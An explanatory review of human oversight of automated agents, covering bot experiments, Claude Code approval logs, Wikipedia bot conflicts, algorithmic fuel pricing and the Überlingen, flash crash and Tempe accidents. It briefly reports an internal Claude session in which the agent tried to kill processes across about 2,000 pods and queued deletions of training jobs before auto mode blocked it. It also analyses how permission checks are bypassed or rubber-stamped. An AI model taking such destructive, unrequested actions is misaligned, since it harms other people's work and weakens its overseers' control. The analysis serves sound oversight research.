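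In most of the games, three bots took the place of three people. Like the players, they could see only their neighbours. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot switched to a colour that reduced its own clashes, if there was one, and otherwise kept its colour. Shirado and Christakis then varied two things:

- **Randomness.** The bots picked a colour at random in none, 10% or 30% of their decisions. At 10%, a bot made a random choice about once every 15 seconds.
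- **Position.** The bots occupied the three positions with the most links, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random.

This gave nine combinations, with 20 games each, to compare with 30 games played only by people. People alone solved 20 of 30 games in time, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with bots whose choices were 10% random, placed in the best-connected positions, solved 17 of 20, with a median time of 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations differed significantly from people alone.

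In the best-connected positions, bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes but made the stuck ones last longer, partly because the people around them also became less random. Bots with 30% randomness broke up stuck clashes but caused more clashes overall. Bots with 10% randomness reduced both the number of clashes and the duration of stuck ones, even between people who had no link to a bot. Researchers could not have observed this indirect effect in an experiment with one person and one bot.

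The noisier the bots were, the less satisfied players became with their neighbours. An overseer who judged bots one at a time and removed every bot that made apparently pointless moves would have removed the ones that helped the group.

Shirado and Christakis also tried an intervention that required knowledge of the whole network. They worked out the solutions beforehand and gave the three best-connected positions fixed colours from one of the solutions. These groups were not significantly faster or slower than the groups with 10% random bots, although 20 games in each condition may have been too few to detect a moderate difference. The bots achieved a similar result without anyone having to solve the puzzle first.

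Only one of nine combinations worked, so luck could have played a part, though two results make that less likely. A test across all the groups found more variation than chance would usually produce (p = 0.024). Shirado and Christakis also ran 20 games in which 340 new players knew that some of their neighbours were bots, and these groups took about as long as those that had not known.

The right amount of randomness probably differs from one system to another. In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) replaced all the people with simple agents and found that the benefit of randomness depended on how it entered the agents' decisions and on the characteristics of the population.

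### Bots that change who works with whom

Players in the colouring game all want the same result, but in a public-goods game each player can pay to benefit others and earns most by letting the others pay. Cooperation usually declines as such a game goes on. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people play such a game in 64 networks, some of which included bots that intervened in the players' choice of partners. With these bots, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. Even a single bot helped, and the method also worked when players knew it was a bot.

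Bots that simply cooperate have a more mixed record. In some of the experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, a few undercover bots of this kind raised cooperation across a network, but in others they made no difference, even when well dispersed. People tend to wait for others to cooperate first, yet when they see many cooperators they become more likely to take advantage of them, so a bot that always contributes is easy to exploit. If a bot instead suggests that cooperators connect with each other and cut ties with everyone else, people have a reason to contribute, because those who don't may lose their partners. In a workplace, though, a system that recommended whom to stop working with would need close oversight.

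Adding bots can also make coordination worse. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a cooperative game in which players had to form groups, with bots that had learned from human behaviour. The bots used information less efficiently than people and adapted more slowly. Mixed groups did worse than groups made up only of people or only of bots. Testing the two kinds of group separately would not have revealed this, so an organisation that plans to combine people and agents has to test the combination it will use.

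### Knowing that a partner is a bot

Bots in the colouring game and the 2020 public-goods game were about as useful when people knew they were bots as when they didn't. In the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, disclosure removed the bots' advantage. The researchers varied the real partner and the label (person or bot) separately, which made it possible to tell why. Comparing people with bots under the same label measures how well each one plays, while comparing the two labels for the same kind of partner measures how participants treat a partner they believe is a machine.

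Yasseri and colleagues use the term "machine penalty" for people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. They cite other experiments in which people were more willing to exploit a machine than a person and felt less guilty about it. That willingness may explain why disclosure mattered in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other games. A player can profit by betraying a bot in the prisoner's dilemma, while nobody gains from a bot's loss in the colouring game. The bots in the public-goods game worked mainly by changing the links between people, so players still had human partners whose cooperation they wanted.

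Tests with disguised bots can therefore overestimate how well the same bots will do once people know they are bots. Hiding a bot's identity would preserve the advantage, but it would deceive the people who deal with the bot, and an overseer who doesn't know which actors are machines can hardly supervise them. Changing the incentives may work better. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced players' bias against partners they took to be machines.

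### When the machine's help ends

Shirado and colleagues (2023) studied how machines changed the way people treated each other. In their experiment, pairs of people steered robotic vehicles with or without automatic help, and some pairs could communicate.

Steering assistance made the drivers less likely to return a concession, even after the assistance had ended. Yasseri and colleagues explain that people establish reciprocity by giving way and returning the favour, and automation can remove the occasions to do so. The same could happen between two teams whose agents settle every scheduling conflict for them. The agents might do this very well, but the teams would have little practice in making concessions when the agents failed.

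### Strangers and colleagues

Most of these experiments involved students or online workers who met only once. In the colouring game, players were anonymous and could see only one another's colours. They earned $2 for taking part and up to $3 for speed, according to the supplement to *Locally noisy autonomous agents*. Two grid operators who are stuck on a problem can phone each other, so random behaviour would probably help them less. It would also be far more dangerous, because a random switching operation could cut off a city, whereas a random colour would only delay the group by a few seconds. The general lesson that an action which looks wrong locally may help the whole is more likely to apply to control rooms than the specific figure of 10% randomness.

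The findings on attention probably carry over best. Automation bias affects experts too, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports it in teams as well as individuals. Experiments have also found it in crews of professional pilots who were explicitly trained to verify what the automation did. A second crew member, even a skilled professional, may therefore not catch what the first one missed.

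It is harder to predict how much a second checker would slacken in a real job. Cymek and colleagues suspect that laboratory experiments underestimate the effect, because participants assume they are being watched. Their session also lasted only about 90 minutes, while a factory inspector might work behind the same reliable robot for years. On the other hand, an inspector might slacken less because they may have to answer for a faulty product, while a student receives course credit whatever they miss.

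The experiments on cooperation are the hardest to apply to organisations. Colleagues have reputations, managers and a shared future, which give them reasons to cooperate that strangers in a short game lack. Those reasons might shrink the machine penalty. But people who work together for years also depend more on favours, so a loss of reciprocity could harm them more than it harms strangers. Yasseri and colleagues point out that an effect which outlasts one encounter is not yet a social norm, because a norm also needs shared expectations and reinforcement over many encounters. Researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer to find out whether a norm develops.

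The ParallelPilot test comes closest to ordinary work, with real coding agents and people who use them regularly, but each participant worked for only 20 minutes at a time. Long and colleagues think that such short sessions may underestimate how hard it is to resume work after a break. A developer who returns to three agents after a weekend has forgotten much more than one who looked away for two minutes, and the agents may have done far more in the meantime.

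## What records and interviews show about systems in use

People in experiments work on assigned tasks, usually for an hour or two, whereas logs of AI agents cover people's own projects over months. The logs record what each user permitted and stopped, but not where the user was looking.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full auto-approval, which lets it act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They interrupted about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

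The two trends are compatible if people change how they supervise. Suppose the agent is about to edit the wrong file. A new user who is asked to approve every step can refuse the edit at the prompt, without interrupting the agent. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt the agent while it works. In general oversight terms, this user has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

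Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and Claude Code's settings at the time started everyone with step-by-step approval. It is also possible that the heaviest users worked differently from the start. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

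People also interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). An interruption rate of 9% therefore overstates how often people caught an error.

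Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they don't catch errors it makes with confidence.

Among Anthropic staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This decline probably reflects a better agent. But the count would also fall if people stopped paying attention, so it is hard to interpret without a measure of results.

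Many customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, and the company can analyse these agents' individual actions but cannot link them into sessions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people were least involved in the work that was hardest to check. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may review the results later without Anthropic seeing it.

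### Approving nearly everything

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic concludes that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, which is more than real users do. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command. Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision, because a plan concerns the developer's own goals and comes before the agent has done the work. A developer may send it back simply because they prefer another design. Still, the 39% makes it unlikely that users defer to the agent on everything.

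Many users have also removed prompts by writing allow-rules, which let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command and 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, since a Python program can also delete files.

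At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Users who found the prompts tiresome could therefore avoid many of them, so the remaining prompts probably went more often to users who still wanted to be asked. That makes a 97% approval rate more worrying than it would be among users in general. An allow-rule also approves every later command it covers, including any that the user who set it would have refused.

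Anthropic then compared the harm done under manual approval with the harm done in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces the prompts. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from account holders who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

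Neither percentage is the risk in an ordinary session, because the safety system had picked these sessions out. The difference between them could also come from how it picked them. In this invented example, the two modes are equally safe:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Sessions flagged in total | 317 | 833 |
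| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, and that alone produced the gap. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic does not report what proportion of sessions its system flagged in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode. Some may keep manual approval on because they work on a live database, where there is more opportunity for serious damage. Session length may bias the comparison the other way, because agents in auto mode work for longer without stopping and so have more chances to cause harm.

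Allow-rules also complicate the comparison, because auto mode ignores the broadest ones while manual mode applies them. Some of the harm in "manual" sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison may be fair to manual approval as people use it, but not to someone who reads every prompt. Randomly assigning new users to a mode, and then checking a random sample of all their sessions, would remove most of these problems.

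During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a shared computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. A permission prompt would have gone only to the person running the session, although the jobs may have belonged to many others, and a log of approvals would not include what those people lost.

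### Bots that undo each other's work

Wikipedia's edit history records every change to an article, whether a person or a bot made it. Volunteers run the bots to repair links, undo vandalism and do other routine work. Bots and people can both revert an edit, which means undoing it by restoring an earlier version of the page. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied how often bots reverted one another in 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years.

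On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. This was mainly because bots edit so much more, and reverts made up a smaller proportion of their edits than of people's. But bots were more likely to revert each other in turn, which happened in 46% of bot pairs with at least one revert, compared with 9% of such human pairs. Bots typically took about a month to respond, since they work through articles systematically, and some exchanges went on for years. The researchers thought these disagreements arose because the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate.

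Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that most of these reverts were disagreements. One of their examples is a redirect, a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the right article. In 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. By the usual definition, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, but the disagreement was only between the human editors. The two bots ran the same code for this task, and both did what their owners intended.

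Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another on Wikipedia articles in seven languages up to the end of 2016. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot did not revert back. About 96% of the reverts were repairs to redirects or to links between language editions. They sorted the reverts by the descriptions that bots attach to their edits, checked samples by hand, and estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

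Large clean-ups make that percentage smaller. In March 2013, for example, Addbot removed links from the English Wikipedia, with approval, because a central database had made them redundant. In 20 days it undid 146,614 edits by other bots. In English articles, Geiger and Halfaker suspected conflict in 2,245 of 244,793 reverts, or 0.9%. As a rough correction, leaving out all 99,694 reverts from 2013 would raise this to at most 1.5%, so the clean-up does not explain why conflict looks rare.

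Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so he had some interest in showing that its bots were under control. But he and Geiger published their data and code, and two researchers from the first study have since accepted the main point. In their 2024 review, Tsvetkova and colleagues describe most reverts between bots as routine maintenance or a reflection of disputes between people.

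The real conflicts are more useful for understanding oversight than the totals. From April 2010, Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened the links, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They reverted each other 41 times before someone noticed, more than two years later. In July 2016, CyberBot II and AnomieBOT also reached 41 reverts on one page, but in four days. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead, and AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage. Several people complained, and the developer switched CyberBot II off and fixed it.

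The slow conflict lasted longer because nothing about it looked urgent. A count of all reverts would not have revealed it among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. An alarm for pairs of bots that revert each other more than twice on the same page would have caught both conflicts, and only 1.5% of the article reverts in the data met that condition. The bots' descriptions of their edits would have helped less, since CyberBot II continued to label its edits as rescuing a source while it was deleting part of one.

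Unlike the two grid operators, Wikipedia's bot owners answer to a common authority. On the English edition, a committee must approve each task before a bot may edit articles, owners must respond to complaints, and any of about 1,250 administrators can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions. So most of the documented conflicts were easy to end once somebody had seen them, but those in which the owners disagreed took longer. Another dispute over Mathbot's links took two months and 17,500 words of discussion to settle.

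### Fuel prices

Software that sets fuel prices automatically became widely available to competing petrol stations in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected retail margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' pricing. Two of them explain the method in an article for competition lawyers (Clark and Ershov, 2023, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them around mid-2017.

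A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead because a station might adopt the software just when its business was changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that promotes the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whatever the local conditions. The method would still give a wrong answer if the head office had at the same time changed something else that affected margins.

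Adopting the software raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

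Matching a rival's price quickly can leave both sellers with little reason to cut prices. Suppose two stations each charge €1.80 a litre. If one cuts its price to €1.78 and the other takes a day to notice, the first wins customers for a day. If the other matches the cut within minutes, the first wins almost nobody and earns 2 cents less on every litre. Where all stations had adopted, they became more likely to answer a rival's cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a rise.

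The rise in fuel margins was an emergent outcome, since one station's adoption of the software was not enough to produce it. A manager who checked the software would see higher profits and conclude that it was working well. A sudden collapse such as the 2010 stock market crash leads to an investigation, but a rise in margins does not look like a malfunction to the people who run the system. Customers pay the higher margins but have no authority over the software. Clark and Ershov add that, according to the software's developers, most users let it run without human intervention.

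The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. The estimates have also changed since an earlier working paper by Assad, which put the increase in margins at 9%, and at 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) points out that nobody knows how far the stations used the same software. The supplier may have linked their decisions if they did, or each may have learned separately that price cuts were unprofitable if they used different products.

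*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines the first possibility in electricity markets, where competing battery operators leave their bids to the same outside companies. It argues that a shared provider turns common information into correlated behaviour, and that this could happen wherever competitors delegate rapid decisions to one supplier.

People can also interfere with such software in ways that help customers. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could decide whether to use a pricing algorithm. They repeatedly overrode it and undercut its prices, and there was only limited evidence that the algorithm reduced competition. The participants were acting as sellers pursuing their own profits, so they were hardly overseeing the algorithm on customers' behalf. According to the paper, real companies may adopt such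 algorithms more readily if they expect them to be profitable.

### How developers describe their oversight

Logs of permission prompts leave out most of what a developer does before and after a session. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

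The developers put a lot of effort into planning. They divided large tasks into pieces small enough to test, argued with the agent about its design, and sometimes wrote the hardest part of the code themselves for the agent to build on. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone on a large project because it would make an important technical decision and then contradict it hours later.

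Developers discussed review after the work more than any other form of oversight. How closely they reviewed code depended on who else would rely on it. A developer whose code belonged to a larger system reported reading and approving "every single line", because colleagues in meetings made decisions that depended on understanding it. Another was happy to let the agent run freely on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. Both could use full auto-approval, in which case a log of prompts would not show that one reviewed the code more closely.

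The developers also described shortcuts for checking an agent's work. Some judged it by the agent's plan, although one complained that agents sometimes went off on a tangent. Many skimmed summaries or function names. Others relied on tests because results are quicker to read than code. Passing tests guarantee less in a network, because the conflicts that Mediratta and colleagues found appeared only in joint tests.

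Developers tended to trust the agent when they lacked the knowledge to check its work. One had released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Comparing agents helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts more as adaptations to pressure than as laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, and people take longer to understand code they did not write. After each correction, the developer has to read everything again in case the agent changed something else. One participant said that critiquing every step was impossible if they had to move fast. Another had to review the output of an agent they could not change, because a different team had set it up and, the participant believed, had also chosen the model.

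The interviews and the logs suggest different things about whether users monitor agents as they work. Anthropic infers from the interruptions that experienced users actively monitor their agents, but most of the developers interviewed never deliberately followed an agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Both accounts could be accurate. Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little to watch, and a user can interrupt a slow agent simply because it is taking too long. The interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that users were following the work.

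The interviews and Anthropic's settings data also differ on limits. Several participants said they constrained their agents, and one regularly updated a list of things the agent must never delete. In the settings data, many users were giving their agents more freedom. This may be because the groups and dates differ. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, almost a year before the settings data, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. People may also remember the limits they set more readily than the prompts they switched off. Their admissions about shortcuts are more credible, since they had little to gain by inventing them.

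### Oversight as a job

Developers check an agent as part of producing something, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) studied people whose whole task was checking. In its workshops, four groups of experts in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants learned that university rules required a human overseer. Each had 20 minutes to check the grades on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

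Many graders tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to identify the AI's strengths and weaknesses and look for points it had wrongly awarded, or to make sure borderline cases were graded fairly. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This might keep an overseer motivated for longer, but there is no reason to expect the AI's mistakes to be in those tests.

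In the discussions, participants asked for a clear description of their role and more insight into how the AI reached its grades. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully to the grading and exchange views with other overseers. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to research on job satisfaction and argue that an overseer needs motivation as well as information and the power to intervene. Logs contain little about motivation. A bored overseer and an interested one may approve the same number of grades, and the difference may appear only when the AI makes an unusual mistake.

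The workshops are better evidence of how the work feels at first than of how people do it over years. A 20-minute exercise cannot reproduce the monotony of a permanent job, and participants knew they were there to criticise the arrangement and design a better one. They also faced no appeals from students about grades.

Overseers also have a practical reason to want to talk to one another. A grader who sees one odd grade from an AI may take it for an isolated mistake, but several graders who compare notes can find that the AI always misreads the same kind of answer. Wikipedia's editors have public discussion pages for this purpose, and a message on one of them finally ended the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot.

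## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators work backwards from one bad outcome, whereas logs and interviews describe how a network normally runs. With recordings from several actors, investigators can often establish who knew what at a given second. How well they can do this varies. Official bodies examined the mid-air collision over Überlingen, the 2010 market crash and the 2018 road death in Tempe, Arizona, but accounts of San Francisco's stalled robotaxis and PocketOS's deleted database depend much more on what the companies involved have said.

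### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

The two aircraft were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision threatens, instructs them to climb or descend. The two TCAS computers coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

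| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, who then try eleven times to phone Zurich |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both begin to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
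| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller acted about a minute too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. Even so, the BFU concluded that his instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS instructions would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

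The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down". TCAS sent nothing to the controller's screen, so he depended on a pilot to tell him by radio. The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory, and then the controller's exchange with the Tupolev occupied the frequency. When the Boeing's report came, 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, the controller had turned to a second workstation to guide a delayed Airbus, whose crew was calling at the same moment. His radar picture did not show the Boeing descending until 8 seconds before the collision.

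Several other safeguards were already unavailable. Technicians were reorganising the system that night and had put the radar into a reduced mode, which disabled the visual collision alert without any indication on the screen. They had also switched off the main telephone lines. The backup line was faulty, so the controller lost time trying to phone the airport about the Airbus. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. A second controller had gone to rest, which managers had allowed for years at quiet times of night. Extra staff in the room could have helped, but nobody had told the controller why they were there.

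The Karlsruhe controllers saw the danger two minutes before the collision but had no authority to direct the aircraft without first consulting Zurich. They could have broadcast a general warning on the emergency frequency. The BFU thought this would have broken the rules and confused everyone, and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

The rules were also unclear about whether the pilots should follow the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, yet it described following the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, and international rules left pilots to use their own judgement.

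### Who has precedence

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. European rules now require this. Under the UK version, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Until then, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre. Authority and responsibility therefore move together, as Flemisch and colleagues proposed for automated vehicles.

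The argument for following TCAS over the controller is that a pilot with seconds left has no better information than TCAS, and that TCAS coordinates both aircraft. A pilot who stops to weigh its instruction against the controller's may run out of time to escape. Both the argument and the rule apply only when TCAS has issued an instruction to manoeuvre. Otherwise, according to *ACAS Bulletin 19*, the controller's clearances always take precedence.

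The collision also exposed a weakness in TCAS. The system could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, so they never reached that separation. Engineers later improved the reversal logic.

The rule has not made pilots follow TCAS instructions reliably. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, analysed radar data from nine million flight hours over Europe, which included 1,373 TCAS instructions. Of those that lasted long enough to judge, pilots had followed 38% correctly within 8 seconds, and in 34% of cases they were moving in the opposite direction. At 12 seconds the figures were 55% and 18%.

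The share moving in the opposite direction is less alarming than it looks, because two thirds of all the instructions were to level off, which TCAS often issues to an aircraft that is climbing or descending fast towards a safe altitude. When the instruction was to climb or descend, as at Überlingen, pilots went the opposite way in 6% to 20% of cases. But they followed only 20% to 25% of these instructions correctly in the time allowed. That time was generous, because radar can record an instruction up to three seconds late, so some pilots had as long as 11 seconds. The study therefore suggests that many pilots do not follow the rule. The aviation journalist David Learmount describes a later near miss in which a Boeing 767 pilot followed a controller's instruction to climb when TCAS had ordered a descent. The other aircraft was also climbing, and the two passed 400 feet apart vertically.

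One response has been an autopilot function, promoted by Airbus, that helps crews fly the manoeuvre correctly. Another is to send TCAS instructions to the ground automatically. Kaminski-Morrow reports that, in research prompted by the collision, controllers learned of an instruction before the aircraft visibly changed course in fewer than 40% of documented cases. Automatic transmission would let them detect 95%. Drozdowski and Michalski's radar data came from such transmissions, so the signal now reaches the ground in much of Europe, but it only helps controllers whose screens display it.

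### US markets, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already fallen by about 4% dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated and issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) twelve days after the crash. The final findings followed on 30 September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

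The final findings on the May 6 flash crash began with a mutual fund company that set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself against falling prices. These contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The company could have left the sale to a human trader, but it used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains.

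That rule assumes heavy trading means plenty of buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 50,000, the algorithm sells 4,500, even though no new buyers want to keep the contracts.

High-frequency traders first bought many of the E-mini contracts, then sold them to limit their own risk. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew, until buy orders for E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level.

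At 2:45:28 pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds because it calculated that the next waiting orders could push the price down too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling for several more minutes.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling afterward. The firms that normally offer to buy and sell these shares had automated systems that stopped when prices moved sharply, so that people could check what was happening. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped that some orders met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. A few shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash.

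Each firm could see public prices and its own orders, but not why the others were selling. The fund had authority over its algorithm and the CME had authority over E-mini trading, but the shares traded on other exchanges. Nobody could both see the whole sequence as it unfolded and stop it. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual S&P 500 shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes after its price moved 10%.

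### Competing explanations of the crash

The CME objected to the emphasis on the fund, noting that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because much of that volume was fast traders passing contracts among themselves, whereas the fund needed buyers who would hold the contracts it sold. The CME also had an interest in defending large customers and its own market.

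Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who studied the E-mini trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders think the price was about to fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. Yet he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash, and had switched off his trading program minutes before the steepest fall. He may have added to the selling pressure, but he was probably not the main cause.

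These explanations are partly compatible. The crash may have required all four factors: an already nervous market, false orders, a badly designed sale and fast resale. In that case, none of them was the sole cause. The official account best explains the feedback between the algorithm and the fast traders. Checking each firm's software separately would miss this feedback.

The evidence that the pause stopped the fall in prices is weaker than the pause's fame suggests. Prices began to rise just after it, and a short break plausibly gave buyers time to return. But there is no comparison case in which the CME let trading continue, so nobody knows whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

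### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its full findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

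The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which left time to brake. But its software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software kept switching her label between "vehicle" and "other". Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

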